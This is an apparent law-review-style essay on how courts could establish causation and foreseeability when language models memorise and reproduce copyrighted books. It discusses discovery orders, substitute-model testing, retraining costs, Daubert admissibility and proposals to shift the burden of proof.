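Technical evidence can inform foreseeability more than any other part of proximate cause. Before paying to train a large model, a developer can train a small one on the same data and check which passages it has memorised. Stella Biderman and colleagues tested forecasts like this on the Pythia models in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023). The largest model had usually memorised the sequences that a smaller one had, but it had also memorised many others. Testing the large model partway through training also missed many of the sequences it had memorised by the end.

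A forecast from a small trial model is better evidence for the author than for the developer. If the trial model completed the disputed passage, the developer had a clear warning. But the large model could still easily have memorised a passage that the trial model did not complete, because larger models need fewer copies to memorise a text, as the Hubble experiments showed. A developer who knows this cannot rely on a clean result from a small model.

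Internal tests of the finished model are more direct evidence, and records of what users asked for may be better still. The notices that Anthropic's guardrails allegedly sent would show that it knew people were requesting lyrics. Since *Cox*, such knowledge is much less useful in a claim for contributory liability, but it is still relevant to what the company could foresee. When the developer learned of the risk also matters, because a test run after the lawsuit began shows that the risk existed, not that anyone knew about it when training or releasing the model.

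The difficulty of extraction can also be measured, but a copy can be foreseeable even when the success rate is low. If a prompt produces the passage 0.1% of the time, one user would need a thousand attempts on average, but a developer whose users send that prompt a million times should expect about a thousand copies. The expected number of copies is the success rate multiplied by the number of times users are likely to try, and only the developer has the usage records to estimate it.

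The answer also depends on how the court describes the harm. Suppose that each of 10,000 books independently has a 1% chance that the model will memorise a passage from it. The developer can be practically certain that the model will memorise a passage from at least one book, and should expect this to happen with about a hundred, but the chance for any particular novel is still only 1%. Tort law usually requires a defendant to foresee the general kind of harm, not its exact victim, which favours the author. Anthropic told a court in 2024 that Claude occasionally reproduced training texts, particularly ones that had escaped deduplication.

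No measurement can determine whether regurgitation is one of the risks that made the developer's conduct wrongful, because that depends on what the wrong was. If training on the novel without permission was unlawful, a word-for-word copy in the output is an obvious example of what the author's rights are meant to prevent. If the training was fair use, as Judge Alsup held in *Bartz*, it was not wrongful, and the author has to identify another wrong, such as releasing a model that outputs the text.

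The answer may be different again if the developer's only wrong was to download the novel from a pirate site instead of buying it. A purchased copy with the same text would have led to the same memorisation. The developer could argue that the harm did not come from what made its conduct wrongful, as with the hunter whose loaded gun fell on a child's toe and broke it. Piracy deprives the author of a sale, which is a different risk from regurgitation. An experiment could confirm that the two files have the same effect on the model, but a judge would have to decide whether that excuses the developer.

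## What a court could accept as proof

In the invented example, the author has the novel, the prompt and the copied passage, but the developer has almost everything else an expert would need to find out what caused the copy.

### Who holds the evidence

| Evidence | What the expert needs | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Copied passages | Access to the chatbot and a log of every attempt | Anyone can collect new outputs; the developer has the usage records and older versions |
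| The probability of a passage | The weights, or the probability of each token | Anyone, for open-weight models such as Llama; otherwise the developer |
| The number of copies in the corpus | The training data and a way to search it | The developer |
| Changes during training | Checkpoints and the order of the data | The developer, except for open research models such as Pythia |
| Influence scores | The weights and training data, and for some methods the checkpoints or code | The developer |
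| A randomised comparison | A record of which texts the developer held out at random | The developer, if it held any out |
| Retraining | The training data, code, settings and a great deal of hardware | The developer |

Outputs are the easiest evidence to collect, but they leave the most room for argument. The New York Times attached 100 examples of GPT-4 output to its complaint, each prompted with a short passage from the start of an article. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts (according to *Generative AI*, a case tracker by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), but both accounts could be true.

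Open weights remove much of this problem. In *Kadrey*, experts for both sides tested Llama on the plaintiffs' books. In tests by the plaintiffs' expert, the Llama model most prone to regurgitation produced fifty tokens from the books 60% of the time, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025). Judge Chhabria considered fifty tokens far too short to harm the market for a book, so the same measurement could help prove memorisation without defeating fair use.

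### What courts have ordered developers to disclose

The authors suing Meta in *Kadrey* asked for all its documents on preventing Llama from outputting copyrighted material. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Public Version of Discovery Order at ECF No. 374* records that they then asked the court to make Meta produce data mentioned in its papers on Llama 2 and Llama 3. The parties disagreed about whether the fine-tuning data contained copyrighted works. Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson observed that the authors could not prove what was in datasets they did not have, and that they did not need to prove their case to get discovery (quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Request for AI Training Data*, 2025).

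The authors got the fine-tuning datasets, but the court found that producing the raw or original data would be unduly burdensome because the datasets were so large, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025). This limits the evidence of causation, because an expert who sees only the fine-tuning data cannot count the copies of a novel in the much larger corpus that the model trained on first.

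One solution is to let the expert search the data on the developer's own computers. OpenAI allowed this in the New York litigation, though the Times told the court in November 2024 that OpenAI's engineers had accidentally erased some of the newspaper's search results. Experts could run many of the tests in the table the same way, without taking away a copy of the data.

Courts have also ordered developers to produce records of users' conversations with their models. In May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered Anthropic to give the music publishers a sample of five million Claude prompts and outputs. Another magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations, and Judge Sidney Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

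These samples can show how often ordinary users receive copied text, but they are less useful for a single novel. If one conversation in ten million contains the disputed passage, a random sample of five million has about a 60% chance of missing it. The logs also don't show which training texts the model learned the passage from. None of these orders required a developer to retrain a model.

### Using a smaller substitute model

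An expert who gets the training data but not the weights could train a smaller model on that data as a substitute. Zhang and colleagues tested this approach on the 124-million-weight GPT-2 in their study of attribution with limited access. They retrained GPT-2 on 50 random subsets of its fine-tuning data and measured how well TRAK scores from various substitute models predicted the results.

Scores from another copy of GPT-2 had a correlation of 0.169 with the retraining results. The correlation was 0.165 for a substitute two-thirds the size and 0.104 for one with 3% as many weights. Using a smaller model therefore reduced accuracy only a little, but the predictions were poor even when the substitute had exactly the same design as the original model.

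The design of the substitute often mattered more than its size. For an image classifier called ResNet-9, a version with a quarter of the weights scored 0.284, close to the 0.324 scored by an identical model. ResNet-18, a larger network with a somewhat different structure, scored only 0.099. Training the substitutes to imitate the original's outputs made little difference, so an author probably cannot make up for missing information by questioning a closed chatbot.

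The largest commercial models have thousands of times as many weights as GPT-2. Zhang and colleagues cite other research in which small substitute models approximated the TRAK scores of models that took hundreds of times more computation to train. But agreement between two sets of TRAK scores does not show that either set predicts the effect of removing a novel from the training data.

The expert could skip the scores and check whether the small model completes the passage when trained with and without the book file. But as with forecasts from a small trial model, completing the passage is stronger evidence about the larger model than failing to complete it.

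Tests on a small model favour the developer. If a small model trained without the file still completes the passage, the large model probably did not need the file either. The author has to prove that the large model would have failed without the file. The small model's failure does not prove this, because the large one might have been able to learn the passage from the web quotations alone.

The author's expert could respond by training models of several sizes, with and without the file. If the completion rate stayed near zero without the file but rose steadily with it as the models grew, it would be more reasonable to expect the same difference in the full-sized model.

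### What full retraining would cost

Published figures give a rough idea of what retraining the actual model would cost. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that the final training run for its V3 model took about 2.8 million GPU-hours, which it priced at $2 each. Meta reported about 7 million GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 70B and 31 million for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion weights. The table uses DeepSeek's price for all these runs and for the smaller of the two training runs that the Hubble researchers costed for an 8-billion-weight model.

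| Model | One run | 20 runs | 40 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubble, 8 billion weights, 100 billion tokens | $15,000 | $300,000 | $610,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | $5.6 million | $112 million | $223 million |
| Llama 3.1 70B | $14 million | $280 million | $560 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | $62 million | $1.2 billion | $2.5 billion |

These estimates are probably low. Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025 put the cost of training the largest Llama model at $170 million, so 20 runs would cost $3.4 billion. The newest models may well cost more.

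Twenty retraining runs is close to the minimum for ruling out chance. Suppose the developer retrains the model 20 times without the file and none of the new models completes the passage. If the file made no difference, the original and the 20 new models were all equally likely to be the one that completed it. The chance that it would be the original is one in 21, just under the 5% threshold that researchers conventionally use.

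That calculation fails if the author searched the whole novel for a passage that the original model happened to complete. With thousands of passages to choose from, the author could probably find one that the original completes and the other 20 do not, even if the file had no effect on any of the passages. Training another 20 models with the file doubles the cost but solves this problem, because nobody chose the passage by looking at the new models' outputs.

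Saved checkpoints can greatly reduce the computation needed to retrain the model without the novel. If the novel appears only in the last tenth of training, the developer can restart from the weights saved just before that point, using about a tenth of the computation of a full run. If the novel also appears early in training, the developer has to go back almost to the beginning.

Even one run of Llama 3.1 70B would cost more than 90 times the maximum statutory damages for one book, so no sensible author would pay for it alone. A class action could spread the cost. Forty runs would cost $560 million in total, or about $1,100 a book if they served the roughly 500,000 books in the *Bartz* settlement. That would still be a lot to spend on proving one element of the claim, since the settlement paid about $3,000 a book.

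### Rule 702 and the *Daubert* factors

In US federal courts, the judge decides whether a jury can hear an expert's evidence. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, as amended in 2023, the party calling the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods that the expert has reliably applied to the case.

The Supreme Court explained how to assess reliability in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), in which two families blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects. Judges can consider whether a method can be tested, whether it has been published and peer-reviewed, what its error rate is, what standards govern its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. Researchers have published work on all four methods below, so the other factors are more useful for comparing them.

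| Method | Testing | Error rate | Standards | General acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-scale retraining | Tests the but-for claim directly | Measurable by repeating the runs | None for the number of seeds or the text that replaces the file | High |
| Retraining a smaller model | Possible across several sizes | Unknown for the largest models | None for how similar the models must be | Common in research, but not as proof of what a larger model memorised |
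| Influence scores | Tested against retraining, often with poor results | High for memorised text | Experts choose damping and other settings | Useful for finding candidates; disputed as a forecast of retraining |
| Randomised comparison | Tests the effect on a group of texts | Calculable from the number of texts | Well developed in medicine and statistics | High for average effects |

Evidence from full-scale retraining should be admissible if the expert has done enough runs. An expert who compared one model trained with the file and one trained without it would struggle to show "sufficient facts or data", because the random seed alone could explain the difference. The expert should fix the number of runs, the replacement text and the definition of a completed passage before starting, to avoid being accused of choosing convenient settings.

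The size of the effect can also determine whether the jury hears the evidence. When *Daubert* returned to the Ninth Circuit in 1995, the court excluded the families' experts partly because none of their statistical evidence showed that the drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects. An expert who found that the book file raised the rate from 50% to 80%, which is less than double, might face the same objection in California, where authors and publishers have filed many of the AI cases. The author could respond with evidence about the particular model, such as runs from its original seed.

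The most relevant precedent for evidence from smaller models is *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997). An electrician with lung cancer blamed his exposure to industrial chemicals, and his experts relied partly on studies of infant mice injected with massive doses. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the experts' testimony because a court may find "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion. Using a model with 1 billion weights as a substitute for one with 405 billion is open to the same objection. Results from models of several sizes would narrow the gap, as would using a substitute with the same design and training data.

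A court could question the relevance of influence scores as well as their accuracy. *Daubert* requires evidence to fit the disputed issue, and ordinary influence functions estimate how the finished model would respond to an adjustment, not what would have happened without the file. A judge should be especially reluctant to let a developer rely on a low score for a passage the model has fully memorised.

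Randomised comparisons have the best statistical foundation and resemble the drug trials that judges already know. But they also have a problem of fit, because an average over thousands of texts is evidence only of general causation. A judge could admit them for that purpose and still find that the author had no evidence about the novel itself.

### The ablation experiments in *Kadrey v. Meta*

Meta had already tested how training on books affected Llama, and some of the results became public through the *Kadrey* lawsuit. Researchers call these experiments ablations, but the published results come from adding books to the training data, not removing them. According to the Ukrainian technology news site dev.ua, adding science, technology and fiction books improved Llama's performance on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, by 4.5%, and adding fiction alone improved it by 6%.

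These experiments suggest that books helped Llama answer questions. They did not measure memorisation, so they are not evidence that any book made the model memorise a passage. Because they concern large groups of books, they also cannot show what one novel contributed.

Meta argued in its *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) that any individual book contributes negligibly to a model's performance and therefore has no meaningful value as training data. The contribution to performance may well be negligible, because other books can teach a model much the same things, but it does not follow that one book has a negligible effect on memorisation. A single file of a novel might add nothing measurable to a model's BoolQ score and still be the only reason the model can recite a page of that novel.

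Wei and colleagues describe Meta as having run additional ablations to justify its choice of training data and fill gaps in the evidence, and they present this as an example for future cases. But Judge Chhabria's summary judgment order does not discuss any ablation by name or rely on one as a test of causation. He did consider Meta's first download of LibGen, a pirate library, which Meta made to test whether the books were good training data. The plaintiffs argued that this copy was not for training and so could not be fair use. He disagreed, calling the test a "reasonable first step" towards training a model.

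The judge accepted that training on books makes language models better at writing long texts. But the authors had offered no evidence on how such training affected the market for their books. To rule for them on market dilution, he would have had to infer that people could and would use Llama to write competing books, and that readers would buy those instead of human-written books, and these authors' books in particular. He would also have had to infer that training on copyrighted books had made Llama meaningfully better at writing such books.

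Meta's ablations are relevant only to the last of those inferences, and they are weak evidence even there. Meta tested its models on yes-or-no questions, which is very different from having them write novels. It would have been more useful to train models with and without copyrighted books, have both write novels, and test which novels readers would buy.

### Shifting the burden of proof

Because developers hold most of the evidence, Wei and colleagues propose changing who has to produce it. Under their fair-learning standard, the plaintiff would first prove ownership and unauthorised copying during training. The court could then require the developer to show that its training decisions did not substantially contribute to memorisation. The court could also draw an adverse inference, presuming that training choices the developer keeps secret led to infringement unless evidence shows otherwise.

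Once the developer disclosed its training details and provided an initial analysis, the burden would shift to the author to identify unfair decisions or gaps in the analysis. Wei and colleagues think it would be impractical to make developers defend every choice. They hope the threat of an adverse inference would encourage developers to document their decisions and hold out random samples of text. It might also persuade developers to run tests they would otherwise avoid for fear of helping plaintiffs.

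Developers can object that the proposal would force them to reveal trade secrets, such as which data they use and how they weight it. Courts can already restrict documents to lawyers and experts, or appoint a neutral expert. Developers can also exaggerate their claims of secrecy. In January, Judge Hixson (2025) told Meta that its proposed redactions to one of his discovery orders might be "excessive or entirely unwarranted". But a court should not draw an adverse inference against a developer that shows its records to the other side's expert and only keeps them from the public.

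Cost is a more serious objection. If disproving causation takes 40 training runs, a developer might settle a weak claim because the experiment would cost more than losing. A small company might be unable to afford the experiment. The outcome would then depend on the presumption, and no one would have found out what caused the memorisation.

Plaintiffs ordinarily have to prove their own case, including causation. In *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), the Supreme Court noted that plaintiffs must often prove facts their opponents know more about, and that discovery is one of the usual remedies. Existing law on adverse inferences is also narrower than the proposal. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them meant to deprive its opponent of them. This rule might apply to a developer that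 deleted checkpoints to frustrate a lawsuit, but not to one that never held out a random sample.

The proposal's first step also seems too easy to satisfy. Developers rarely dispute the copying, so almost every author in the corpus could shift the burden, including those whose books the model barely memorised. Requiring the author to show that the model can complete a substantial passage would remove most weak claims.

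Shifting the burden of proof might also help authors less than Wei and colleagues hope. Fair use is a defence, so Meta already had the burden of proving it in *Kadrey*. Meta's expert testified that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on sales of the authors' books. The authors had no empirical evidence to the contrary, and they lost. A developer could similarly answer a memorisation claim with evidence that the average effect is close to zero, and the author would then have to prove that their novel was an exception.

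A narrower rule would require developers to disclose what they can find out without much work. The disclosure could include the number of copies and near-copies of the novel in the corpus, how many times the model was trained on them, the model's probability of completing the passage at each saved checkpoint, and the results of any tests on held-out text. If a developer refused, the court could presume that the missing information favoured the author. Neither side would have to retrain the model unless it wanted to rely on the result.
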